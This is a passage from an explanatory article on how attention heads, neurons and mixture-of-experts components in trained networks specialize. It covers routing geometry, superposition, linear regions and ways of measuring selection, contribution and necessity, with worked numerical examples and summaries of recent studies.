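# How attention heads, neurons and experts in trained neural networks divide up the input

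## What heads, neurons and experts are, and how a division of labor is measured

A neural network consists of layers of simple computing parts, most of them copies of a few designs. Before training, parts of the same design differ only in the random numbers they start with. After training, they often respond to different inputs. In a language model, for example, one part may be active mainly on legal text and another mainly where a bracket needs closing. Researchers call this specialization and have studied it mainly in parts called attention heads, neurons and experts.

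That research addresses three questions. Do the components divide up areas of an input space, subjects, or operations? How does training produce the division without anyone assigning roles? And does the division help or hinder an auditor who wants to establish what a model does, or cannot do, by examining its components one at a time? The answers depend heavily on the measure, and researchers have used "specialization" to describe the results of quite different measurements.

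### Inside a transformer layer

Nearly every current language model is a transformer. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is the token's hidden state. Each layer computes updates and adds them to the hidden state, so the state after many layers is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream. *From Concepts to Components* (2025) writes the state of one token after layer $l$ as

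$$r_l = r_{l-1} + \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_{l,h} + m_l$$

where $a_{l,h}$ is what attention head $h$ adds and $m_l$ is what the layer's feed-forward block adds. The plus signs are what make it possible to study components separately. An investigator can measure one term of the sum, or delete it and run the rest of the model without it. The formula leaves out a normalization step, which for a fixed input mostly just rescales the terms, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, explain in their survey of the field. The bigger catch is that later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole sum, so the eventual effects of two components need not add up even though their immediate outputs do.

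An attention head moves information between tokens. It multiplies each hidden state by three learned matrices to get three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update the token at position $t$, the head compares that token's query with the keys of the positions available to it and turns the comparisons into weights:

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

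Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and softmax converts a list of scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights. In "Marie put the cup down because she was tired", a head processing "she" might give "Marie" a weight of 0.9 and spread the other 0.1 over the remaining words, so nearly all of what it adds to "she" would come from "Marie". A layer runs many heads in parallel, and training adjusts all of them together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the heads as several simultaneous memory reads but warns that they are not independent learners.

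The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on one token at a time. Whatever it "knows" about the surrounding text has to have arrived earlier through attention. In the variant common in current models, the block computes a long list of intermediate numbers, one for each neuron:

$$h_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot x)\,(u_j \cdot x)$$

The vectors $g_j$ and $u_j$ are the neuron's learned input weights and $x$ is the hidden state. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes strongly negative ones close to zero, so the first factor works as a gate on the second. Each neuron also has one output vector $w_j$, and the block's output is the sum of $h_j w_j$ over all neurons. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) put it in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector, so the input changes only the size and sign of what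 the neuron adds.

In Barez and colleagues' summary of the usual split, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while feed-forward blocks often transform features and retrieve facts. Researchers have observed both tendencies in trained models.

### The mixture-of-experts layer

A dense network uses every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces the one feed-forward block with $E$ parallel blocks, the experts, and runs only $k$ of them for each token. A small learned matrix, the router, does the choosing. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, set out the standard recipe. The router multiplies the hidden state by its matrix $W_r$ to get one score per expert. A softmax turns the scores into weights $g_i$. The layer keeps the set $\mathcal{T}$ of the $k$ experts with the highest weights, runs those, and adds up their outputs:

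$$g(x) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_r x), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{T}} g_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and runs two per token, and the router gives a token scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. The softmax turns these into weights of 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The layer runs only Experts 1 and 2, and outputs 0.64 times the first result plus 0.24 times the second. Some models apply the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, which here would give weights of 0.73 and 0.27. Some also add shared experts, which run on every token regardless of the router's scores.

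Each row of the router's matrix belongs to one expert, and an expert's score is high when the hidden state points in the direction of that expert's row. The router therefore scores experts using only the position of the hidden state. It can pick out French tokens, for example, only if earlier layers have moved their hidden states in a distinct direction.

The design is meant to save computation. The models trained in *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) have 128 experts per layer, with eight active for each token, and use about 1 billion of their 14 billion parameters at a time. OLMoE, an open model used in much of this research, has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and also runs eight per token. Each layer chooses experts separately for each token, and Expert 5 in one layer has no particular connection with Expert 5 in the next. Wang and colleagues observe that in ordinary MoE models, the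 tokens of a single input spread over so many experts that most or all of them run during a task. An extra training penalty, the load-balancing loss, usually adds to this spread by discouraging uneven use of the experts.

Each expert is a feed-forward block, so it contains neurons. A claim that is true of an expert may not be true of its neurons, and vice versa. For example, an expert could process text on several unrelated subjects while each of its neurons responds to only one.

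### Regional, topical and functional specialization

In regional specialization, components handle different areas of a continuous input space. For example, in a network that predicts temperature from latitude and longitude, one expert might handle the north-west of the map. This kind of specialization is the easiest to draw, and theorists can sometimes prove things about it. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* (2026) examines when a mixture that is accurate as a whole also gives accurate estimates of its individual experts. Under simplifying assumptions, including that the right number of experts is known in advance, it finds that overall accuracy is not enough. Running fewer experts at once makes them easier to tell apart at any given input, but it also changes how much one can learn about each expert across the map. If an expert never runs in the south, for instance, there is very little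 evidence about what it would do there.

Topical specialization is specialization in particular subjects, languages or kinds of document. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found an expert in layer 4 of OLMoE that works mostly in legal and patent documents and raises the probability of words such as "patents" and "inventor".

Functional specialization means specializing in an operation, such as closing open brackets. In layer 15 of the same model, Herbst and colleagues found an expert that is active inside LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical typesetting, and strongly promotes closing brackets.

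Two studies could measure that last expert correctly and still label it differently. LaTeX occurs mainly in scientific writing, so a study that sorted documents by subject would find the expert active on mathematics and physics, and might well label it a mathematics expert. A study that looked at the tokens it promotes would label it a bracket closer. Researchers still disagree about whether experts in language models divide text by topic in any strong sense, and much of the disagreement involves conflicts like this one, between labels based on different measurements.

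### Several jobs in one component

A single component often seems to have several jobs, though an auditor would prefer that it had one. The best-known case is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Barez and colleagues define the term more strictly than most, requiring that the neuron be strongly active for two distinct concepts and that intervening on those activations change the model's behavior for both.

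The leading explanation has been superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated in very small networks. A feature is any property of the input that a network represents. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are nearly at right angles. If a network stores each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons, it can use these nearly perpendicular directions to store more features than it has neurons. The features then interfere with one another, because each active feature looks like faint activity in some of the others.

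The test network compressed a list of features $x$ into a shorter vector, $h = Wx$, and was trained to reconstruct the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions, and features that were always present, the network kept only the two most important features. When the features were mostly absent, it stored extra ones by letting them overlap. A comparison network without the ReLU never stored extra features.

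Features that overlap interfere with each other less often when they are rare. In the simplest case, two features share one axis and point in opposite directions. When only one is present, the other's readout is negative and the ReLU sets it to zero. Errors arise only when both are present, which happens in one input in 400 if each occurs independently in 5 percent of inputs.

If superposition is common in large models, the inputs that make a neuron fire will be a mix of unrelated things, and an auditor needs a different unit of analysis. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to represent an activation vector with a few active entries, or latents, from a large learned dictionary, and to reconstruct the vector from those entries alone. For OLMoE, Lasy and colleagues trained dictionaries of 32,768 latents and allowed 32 to be active per token. Ideally, each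 latent represents one feature. But latents are only proxies found by a second model, which has errors of its own, and Barez and colleagues caution that many such features may play no causal part in the model under study.

Since October 2026, several researchers have argued that the field gave up on neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements and found that 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata also estimates that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, but notes that this figure depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing.

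*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds the token "John" both in a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron fires on unrelated subjects but has the same effect on the output each time. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases. This result is compatible with the older finding that neurons fire on unrelated things, because that finding is about their inputs rather than their outputs.

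### Selection: was the component used?

Selection is the easiest evidence to collect, and for experts it is exact, since the router either picks an expert or does not. The comparison requires care. Suppose a corpus has 100,000 tokens, 1,000 of them medical, and a layer has four experts with one active per token.

| | Medical tokens | Other tokens | All tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 400 | 24,600 | 25,000 |
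| Experts 2–4 | 600 | 74,400 | 75,000 |
| Whole corpus | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Expert 1's selection rate is 40 percent on medical tokens (400 out of 1,000) and 25 percent on the corpus as a whole, so its enrichment for medicine is 40/25, or 1.6. An enrichment of 1 would mean that medical tokens were no more likely than average to go to Expert 1. The difference is clear, because if tokens were independent draws, chance would typically move the count only about 14 either way from the expected 250. The real margin is wider, since tokens from the same document are not independent. But Expert 1 is not a medical expert, because 24,600 of the 25,000 tokens it processes, or 98.4 percent, are not medical.

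The second statement would hold however strongly the router favored Expert 1 for medical tokens. Even if the router had sent it every medical token in the corpus, which would have raised its enrichment to the maximum of 4, 96 percent of the tokens it processed would still have been non-medical, because it receives 25 percent of all tokens and medical tokens are only 1 percent of the corpus. The same arithmetic applies to real models such as OLMoE, which runs eight of 64 experts on each token. An OLMoE expert with an average load sees 12.5 percent of tokens, and a subject that makes up 1 percent of the corpus can account for at most 8 percent of those. Lasy and colleagues make the general point with Spanish, arguing that an expert that fires often on Spanish text will have many other roles, and that Spanish will be a small fraction of what it does over a broader distribution.

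Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, apply the same kind of ratio to neurons within experts. They identify the neurons that matter for exactly one domain, then divide that domain's share of such neurons within an expert by its share across the whole layer. The shares within an expert sum to one, so no expert can score above 1 for every domain, and a heavily used expert is not mistaken for a specialist in all of them.

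Enrichment computed from small counts also needs a baseline. If the corpus had contained only ten medical tokens and Expert 1 had taken four, its enrichment would again be 1.6, but that would be almost no evidence of specialization. Herbst and colleagues therefore compare each expert with a simulated one that draws the same number of tokens at random from those the layer processes.

The choice of tokens can also distort the measurement. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that neurons inside experts look unusually selective only when measured on the tokens that the router sends them. The router has already sorted those tokens, and in two MoE models, sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from the sorting.

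### Contribution: how much did it add?

A selected expert may still output a vector close to zero. Herbst and colleagues therefore measure an expert's contribution as the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$, which is the router's weight times the length of the expert's output. An expert with a weight of 0.6 and an output of length 1 contributes 0.6, less than the 1.0 from an expert with a weight of 0.2 and an output of length 5. Counting selections would treat the two as equal, and ranking them by router weight would put them in the wrong order.

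To score a neuron inside an expert, Zhou and colleagues multiply the expert's routing weight, the neuron's activation and the length of the neuron's output vector. They square this product for each token in a body of text, add up the squares and take the square root of the sum. A neuron with a weak activation and a long output vector can therefore score as high as one with a strong activation and a short output vector.

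Contribution, unlike selection, also makes sense for heads and for neurons in dense networks, because those components run on every token. But a long vector may have no effect, because later layers may ignore its direction or another component may cancel it. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed single experts from OLMoE and measured how far the layer's output moved. The shift was 41 times larger in the last layer than in the first, and in the last layer an expert's router weight on a given token helped predict how much removing it would hurt. In Qwen1.5-MoE, the size of the shift grew comparably, but router weight did not help predict the harm.

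### Necessity: what breaks without it?

Ablation directly tests whether a model needs a component. The investigator sets the component's output to zero, runs the model again and records the change in loss. For a language model, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token. Ablation is the only one of the three kinds of evidence that involves intervening on the model, so only it supports a claim about what a component causes.

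Engmann and colleagues tested whether measures that are easier to compute can predict which experts are necessary in OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. They took four statistics that engineers use to decide which experts to delete, including how often the router picks an expert and how strongly the expert activates. At 200 token positions in each of five layers per model, they removed the active expert that ranked highest on the statistic, then the one that ranked lowest, and compared the damage. Removing the top-ranked expert did not reliably do more damage in any of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer. The researchers acknowledge that tests with 200 positions each could have missed small effects, but a strong link would have shown up.

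Part of the reason is redundancy. In layers 0 to 9 of OLMoE, removing seven of the eight active experts at a single layer raised the average loss by less than 0.083, so the typical probability of the correct token fell by no more than about 8 percent. Doing the same in the last layer raised the loss by 0.431, a drop of about 35 percent in that probability. Where almost any expert can be removed without much harm, the experts differ too little in importance for a ranking to be very informative.

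Redundancy also limits what a null result can show. If either of two components can do a job alone, removing just one changes nothing, so an auditor who tests components one at a time will wrongly conclude that neither matters. This problem is most serious when the auditor wants to show that a model lacks some ability. Barez and colleagues list that among the tasks that most require looking inside the model, since behavioral tests can only confirm that an ability is present.

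Positive results are easier to interpret, but they also vary in strength. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) built a model with very simple experts, each designed to carry one meaning. When they suppressed an expert they had labeled geographic, the probability of geographic words fell by 23 percent. The effect matched the label, but more than three quarters of the probability remained, so other parts of the model also carried geographic information.

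For Expert 1 in the medical example, a proper test would compare how much loss rises on its 400 medical tokens and on its 24,600 others when the expert is removed. A large rise on both would indicate a generally useful expert with a slight bias toward medical tokens. If loss rose sharply only on the medical tokens, that would suggest the expert has a function specific to medicine, even though few of its tokens are medical. The other 600 medical tokens never pass through Expert 1, so removing it could affect them only indirectly, through later attention to tokens it would have changed.

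## How neurons and experts split a continuous input space into regions

Regional specialization is easy to draw when the input is a point on a map or a pixel in a picture. The same geometry applies inside language models, where the points are hidden states, but nobody can draw the whole space.

### From one neuron to many linear pieces

A ReLU neuron splits its input space into two regions. It computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b)$, where $w$ holds its input weights and $b$ is a learned constant. Its output is zero where $w \cdot x + b$ is negative and equals $w \cdot x + b$ elsewhere. The boundary between the regions is a point if the input is a single number, a straight line if the input is a pair of numbers, and a flat surface called a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

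Two neurons are enough to compute the absolute value of a number:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

At $x = 3$ the two neurons output 3 and 0, and at $x = -3$ they output 0 and 3, so each is active alone on half of the line. Adding a third neuron that contributes $-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ leaves the function unchanged below 1 but makes it equal $2 - x$ above 1. Two neurons are active there, and their slopes of 1 and −2 add up to −1, so neither neuron alone determines the function on that piece of the line.

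An activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off. As long as the pattern stays the same, each ReLU either always outputs zero or always passes its input through unchanged, so the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. In a network with two inputs, each first-layer neuron divides the plane in two along a line, with the neuron on at one side and off at the other. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven regions, and 100 lines cut it into 5,051. These regions result from combining the divisions made by all 100 neurons.

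Neurons in later layers have bent borders because earlier layers have already folded the input space. A second-layer neuron that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(|x| - 1)$ is on below −1 and above 1 but off in between, so the area where one deep neuron is on need not be connected or convex (a convex set contains the straight line between any two of its points). However, the inputs that share one full activation pattern always form a convex set, as Hanin and Rolnick (2019) prove in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*.

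### How many pieces trained networks use

Folding lets the possible number of pieces grow very fast with depth. *Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves an upper limit on the number of pieces that a straight line through a ReLU network's input space can cross. The limit is the product of the layer widths after adding 1 to each, so a network with three layers of 32 neurons can have at most $33^3$, or 35,937, pieces along a line.

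Trained networks have far fewer pieces than this. Hanin and Rolnick trained a network of exactly that size on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and counted the pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to 96 throughout training, about one piece per neuron. Their theorem explains the low count at initialization. In a randomly initialized network with well-behaved weights, the average number of pieces grows no faster than the number of neurons raised to the power of the input dimension, whatever the depth. To create many more pieces, a typical neuron would have to switch on and off repeatedly along the line. That requires large or precisely coordinated weights, which random initialization does not produce and gradient descent apparently seldom finds.

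They also trained the network to memorize random labels for points in a plane, a task where extra pieces should help. The network started with about 4,608 pieces, which is $96^2/2$. The number rose as it memorized more points, but only by a small factor, and training failed with the most points. Qi and colleagues studied these difficult cases by enumerating every piece within a bounded area. In their small networks, adding more randomly labeled points could sharply reduce the number of pieces. In the hardest settings, the network also failed to form useful boundaries between the classes, so a low count can accompany a failed solution as well as a simple one.

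The training objective also affects the number of pieces. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, counted pieces in a plane through three MNIST images. A network trained with labels had about 7,200 pieces when it reached 83.7 percent accuracy. One trained without labels, to give altered copies of an image similar representations, had 4,297 at 83.5 percent. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that many neighboring pieces in trained networks have nearly the same linear function. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) found that, in networks with one hidden layer, the data can occupy far fewer activation patterns after training than even the estimate of one piece per neuron.

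### Where the borders move during training

Neuron borders can move a good deal while the total stays roughly constant. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, tracked how many neuron borders pass close to a given input. They placed test points a small distance $r$ from the input in several perpendicular directions, then counted the neurons that were on at some of these points and off at others. Such a neuron must have a border running through the neighborhood. The method is approximate in later layers because they distort the neighborhood, but they found little distortion when $r$ was small.

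In a four-layer network trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the number of borders near the data fell, rose, then fell again from about step 10,000. Drawings of a two-dimensional slice of the input space showed that the borders had gathered around the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, leaving larger linear pieces around the training images. Humayun and colleagues call this region migration. At about the same time, the network began to correctly classify adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool it. The researchers argue that the migration produces this late gain in robustness. The timing supports their argument, but an experiment that moved the borders directly would be stronger evidence.

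The migration also changes what it means for a neuron to handle an area. Late in training, many neurons in these networks differ mainly in how they treat inputs near the decision boundary, and they respond uniformly around the typical examples an investigator would most likely try.

This picture is only approximate for current language models. The Swish neurons described earlier have a soft transition instead of a sharp border, and their output on the active side is curved because they multiply two functions of the input. Each neuron's gate still splits the space of hidden states roughly in half.

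### The shape of an expert's region

A router draws its borders by comparison. Write $w_i$ for expert $i$'s row of the router matrix and $b_i$ for an optional constant. Expert $i$ outscores expert $j$ wherever

$$(w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (b_i - b_j) > 0$$

This is a half-space, the same shape as the region where a first-layer neuron is on. If the layer runs one expert per token, expert $i$'s region consists of the points where it scores higher than all $E - 1$ other experts, which is an intersection of half-spaces. The region is convex because if each inequality holds at two points, it also holds at every point between them, where its left side is a weighted average of two positive numbers. The softmax does not change the regions, since it preserves the order of the scores.

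The standard recipe given earlier has no constants, so multiplying $x$ by a positive number never changes which expert is chosen. Only the direction of the hidden state matters, and each region is a cone with its tip at the origin, as *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson, 2025) points out. With constants, the regions form a power diagram, as *Sparsity is Combinatorial Depth* (Su, Gong and colleagues, 2026) notes. A power diagram is related to the map you get by assigning every address in a city to its nearest post office.

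Chaudhari and colleagues drew the cones for very small models with two input features and three experts, one of which ran per input. Three copies of the model differed only in their initial weights, but they learned to divide the inputs differently, and the copies that used more experts reached a lower loss. One copy sent every input to a single expert and ended with a loss of 0.08. Another used two experts and reached 0.04. The third reached 0.025, with one expert for inputs with only the first feature, one for inputs with only the second, and one for inputs with both.

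When a layer runs several experts per token, the area where a given expert runs may not be convex. The router picks a particular group of $k$ experts wherever every member outscores every nonmember. That takes $k(E-k)$ comparisons, so each group's region is again an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. But an expert belongs to many groups, and it runs in the union of their regions. Suppose the input is a single number $x$, three experts have scores of $x$, $-x$ and $-1$, and the layer runs two of them. At $x = 2$ the scores are 2, −2 and −1, so Experts 1 and 3 run. At $x = -2$, Experts 2 and 3 run. At $x = 0$, Expert 3 has the lowest score and does not run. Expert 3 therefore runs only where $x < -1$ or $x > 1$.

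With 64 experts and eight chosen per token, as in OLMoE, there are about 4.4 billion possible groups of experts, and each expert belongs to about 553 million of them. Su and colleagues prove that suitable weights can give every group its own region, and derive from this that the maximum number of linear pieces is much higher for an MoE layer than for a dense layer using the same amount of compute. Trained MoE layers may not come close to this maximum, since dense networks fall far short of theirs.

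Routing inputs to groups of experts also makes single experts harder to identify. *When Does Sparse Routing Help?* compares an estimated mixture with the true one by finding where the two routers' regions overlap and bounding the error separately in each overlap. With four experts and two chosen per input, each router has six possible groups, so there can be up to 36 overlaps.

All these regions lie in the space of the router's inputs, which need not resemble the original input space. Suppose an earlier layer turns $x$ into $h = |x|$, and a router that selects one expert per input selects Expert A whenever $h > 1$. Expert A then has one connected region in $h$ but two in $x$, $x < -1$ and $x > 1$. Two investigators could plot the expert correctly, one against $h$ and the other against $x$, and disagree about whether it has one function or two.

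### Experts that divide physical space

The idea of giving each expert its own area goes back at least to the 1991 mixture of local experts, which is covered later with training. *Spatial Mixture-of-Experts* (Dryden and Hoefler, 2022) presents a particularly clear modern version, a layer designed for data on a fixed grid, such as weather maps. Its router does not depend on the input values. It is a table with one learned number for each expert at each grid location, and at every location the layer runs the experts with the highest numbers. After training, each location uses the same experts for every input.

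The layer was first tested on simulated heat spreading across a 64-by-64 grid. Each location had one of three materials, which conducted heat at different rates, and the network had to predict the next time step without a map of the materials. The layer had three experts, each a small filter of nine weights, and applied one at each location. It predicted every location to within 1 percent, and its learned map and filters matched the true materials. An ordinary convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere, predicted 91.3 percent of locations to within 1 percent and seemed to have learned an average rate of heat flow. A network with separate weights at every location matched the layer's accuracy, but it needed three times as many parameters and 110 passes through the data instead of eight.

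The router needed an extra training signal to learn this map. With ordinary training, it rarely changed its initial random choices, and the score was 91.5 percent. Dryden and Hoefler's signal treated the choice of expert as a mistake wherever that expert's error was among the largest 30 percent, and raised the router's scores for the experts that had not run. This brought the score to 96.7 percent. It reached 100 percent when they also shrank the updates that experts received from those locations, so that experts learned less from areas the router would probably assign to others.

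With six experts for the three materials, accuracy stayed perfect, but some experts learned duplicate filters. A border between two experts' regions may therefore separate inputs that both experts filter in the same way.

The experiments on real weather used an established convolutional network with its main layers replaced by spatial ones. Each spatial layer had 256 experts, 128 of which ran at any location. The networks predicted geopotential at the 500 hPa pressure level, which describes large-scale circulation, and temperature at 850 hPa, closer to the ground. The numbers are typical errors, so lower is better.

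| Network | Geopotential, 3 days (m²/s²) | Geopotential, 5 days (m²/s²) | Temperature, 3 days (K) | Temperature, 5 days (K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 316 | 563 | 1.80 | 2.84 |
| Learned map | 278 | 530 | 1.69 | 2.65 |
| Random fixed map | 328 | 572 | 1.89 | 2.96 |

The learned map cut the three-day geopotential error by 12 percent. Doubling the number of filters in the undivided network helped much less, so extra size does not explain the gain. The random map did worse than no division, because each expert learned from fewer locations and those locations had nothing in particular in common. Starting the table with half the experts assigned to land and half to sea improved the results further, even though every network already received the land–sea map as an input.

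The advantage depends on the task. ImageNet is a collection of photographs in which an object can appear almost anywhere. Spatial layers improved a standard network's results on it, but an undivided network of comparable size did even better.

A network can also store an image or a shape. In an implicit neural representation, the network takes a coordinate and returns, for example, the color of an image at that point, so its weights encode one particular image. *Neural Experts* (2024) applies mixtures of experts to such networks. If the router receives only the coordinate, we can run it at every pixel and color the image by expert, much as with the weather grid.

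### Routing image patches

Most vision models with experts route on content. They cut an image into small square patches and treat each patch as a token, so the router receives a hidden state and its regions lie in a learned space. V-MoE, an early large example described in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021), ran one or two experts per patch. Random noise added to the router's scores during training changed about 15 percent of choices in earlier layers but only 2 to 3 percent in deeper ones. Noise of a fixed size can only change close decisions, which suggests that many more patches in early layers had nearly tied scores and so were near a boundary between regions.

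Experts that are routed by content may not specialize in areas of physical space, even when the task calls for it. In the heat experiment, Dryden and Hoefler also tried a network in the style of V-MoE, which got 93.8 percent of locations within 1 percent. They attribute the shortfall to routing whole patches of 16 grid points, which is too coarse for experts to specialize in individual locations.

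Multimodal models send image patches and text tokens through the same experts. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) examined three of these models using equal numbers of patches and text tokens, so an expert with no preference would receive 50 percent text. In Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, the experts formed two groups. The largest cluster on the image side, 462 experts, received at most 5 percent text. The text side had a weaker preference, with a peak at 60 to 65 percent text. Gemma 4 showed a similar split, but most experts in Kimi-VL, which has half as many per layer, were close to neutral.

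Marsili and colleagues tested whether image patches with similar hidden states tend to share a source dataset, an average color or a position in the image. For each patch, they found the nearest neighbors of its hidden state and counted how many had the same label. Each of the three labelings had 12 equally common labels, so random neighbors would match about 8 percent of the time. Neighbors matched on dataset much more often than on color or position. The experts in these models therefore probably do not divide pictures into areas such as top left and bottom right. However, the test looked at hidden states rather than the router's choices, and datasets can differ in texture or image quality as well as subject.

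A second test used a single collection of photographs, with 200 classes of object, to avoid differences between datasets. For each pair of classes, the researchers measured the overlap between the sets of experts regularly used for each class. Classes with more closely related meanings tended to share more experts, even when they looked quite different, as jellyfish and sea slugs do. The correlation between distance in meaning and overlap was −0.38, so distance in meaning accounts for about 14 percent of the variation in overlap between pairs. This is evidence of a real tendency, but a weak basis for predicting which experts any particular pair will use.

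Marsili and colleagues also measured routing sharpness, or how unevenly the router spreads its weight over the experts it picks. Text tokens had sharper routing than image patches in all three models. Medical, mathematical and satellite inputs had similar profiles within each modality, so sharpness depended more on modality than on domain. This is consistent with the evidence that domains use different experts, because two tokens can go to entirely different experts and still divide their weight in the same proportions. The top expert's average share of the weight never exceeded half for either text or image tokens, so neither kind came close to relying on a single expert.

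### When a regional division can be checked

The division of labor in the heat experiment is very easy to check because the router's choices depend only on location. 4,096 table lookups show where each expert runs for every possible input, and someone who knows the true materials can compare the result with a map of them. Lookups also cover every possible input for the weather network, but the results are harder to interpret because half of the 256 experts run at each location and nobody has a correct map to compare them with.

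In a learned space, a complete map is out of reach. Drawings of the kind Humayun and colleagues made show one flat slice, usually through three training examples, and most points on such a slice do not correspond to realistic inputs. What an investigator can compute exactly is the situation of one token. If the router has picked expert $i$ and not expert $j$, and their scores are $s_i$ and $s_j$, the distance from the hidden state to the border between them is

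$$\frac{s_i - s_j}{\lVert w_i - w_j \rVert}$$

In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and two experts per token, the closest decision is between Experts 2 and 3, whose scores differ by 1. If every pair of router rows differs by a vector of length 2, changing the hidden state by less than 0.5 cannot alter the selection. This guarantee does not show which changes to the original text or image would keep the hidden state within that distance. A claim that an expert never runs on medical images would need to cover every hidden state that a medical image could produce.

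Another approach is to describe the kind of hidden state a region contains. Marsili and colleagues pass each expert's router row through the part of the model that normally turns hidden states into words, and read off the ten highest-scoring tokens. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, experts whose tokens looked medical ran more often on medical images, and the same pattern held for mathematical and satellite experts. But the tokens only indicate the direction in which an expert's score rises fastest, and reveal little about where its region ends. Some tokens were word fragments, punctuation marks or line breaks, and the model used to sort tokens by subject sometimes labeled even these as medical or mathematical.

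## How attention heads divide positions, image areas and subject matter

An attention layer has no router, unlike an MoE layer, so all of its heads run on every token. Any division of labor must therefore come from differences in what the heads do at each token.

### Where a head looks and what it writes

If $x_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$, head $h$ adds this vector to the token at position $t$:

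$$a_h(t) = \sum_i A^h_{t,i}\,\left(W^h_O W^h_V x_i\right)$$

The attention weights $A^h_{t,i}$ come from the head's query and key matrices and determine how much information the head takes from each position. The part in brackets determines what that information is, using the value matrix $W^h_V$ and an output matrix $W^h_O$, which converts the head's short value vectors back to the length of a hidden state.

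A head can specialize in which positions it attends to or in what it outputs. Some heads in translation models put their largest weight on the previous word at least 90 percent of the time, whatever that word is. The output of one head in the image model CLIP varies mainly with the colors in the picture.

Where an attention head attends does not reveal what information it passes on, or vice versa. Two heads could both attend to the previous word, one passing on whether it is plural and the other how it is spelled, and their attention maps would be identical. Most early work on text models measured attention maps, while the main study of CLIP measured outputs, so a head's "role" means different things in the two literatures.

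### Positional, syntactic and rare-word heads

The classic results come from machine translation. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French. They focused on the encoder, the half of the model that processes the English sentence. It had six layers of eight heads each. They traced the model's predictions back through the network to estimate how much each head contributed to them, and found that a few heads in each layer mattered far more than the others. Many of these had one of three roles.

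Positional heads met the 90 percent criterion above for attending to a neighboring word. Syntactic heads linked words in a particular grammatical relation, such as a verb and its subject. To qualify, a head had to beat a rule that always guessed the relation's most common relative position by at least 10 percent. In a model trained on film subtitles, the best verb-to-subject head was right 77 percent of the time, against 45 percent for the rule. The best noun-to-adjective head was right 81 percent of the time, against 80 percent for the rule, so it did not qualify. One head in the first layer attended to rare words. In the subtitles model, it picked out the rarest token in 66 percent of sentences, excluding those made up entirely of very common tokens.

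Voita and colleagues then tested how many heads the model needed. They multiplied each encoder head's output by a learned gate and continued training the encoder with a penalty on the number of open gates. On the WMT translation data, removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads lowered the BLEU score, which rates overlap with reference translations from 0 to 100, by only 0.15. On subtitles, a model with four encoder heads stayed within 0.25 BLEU of the full model. When 17 heads remained, they still covered all the roles the researchers had identified. With fewer, some positional heads began to track syntax as well.

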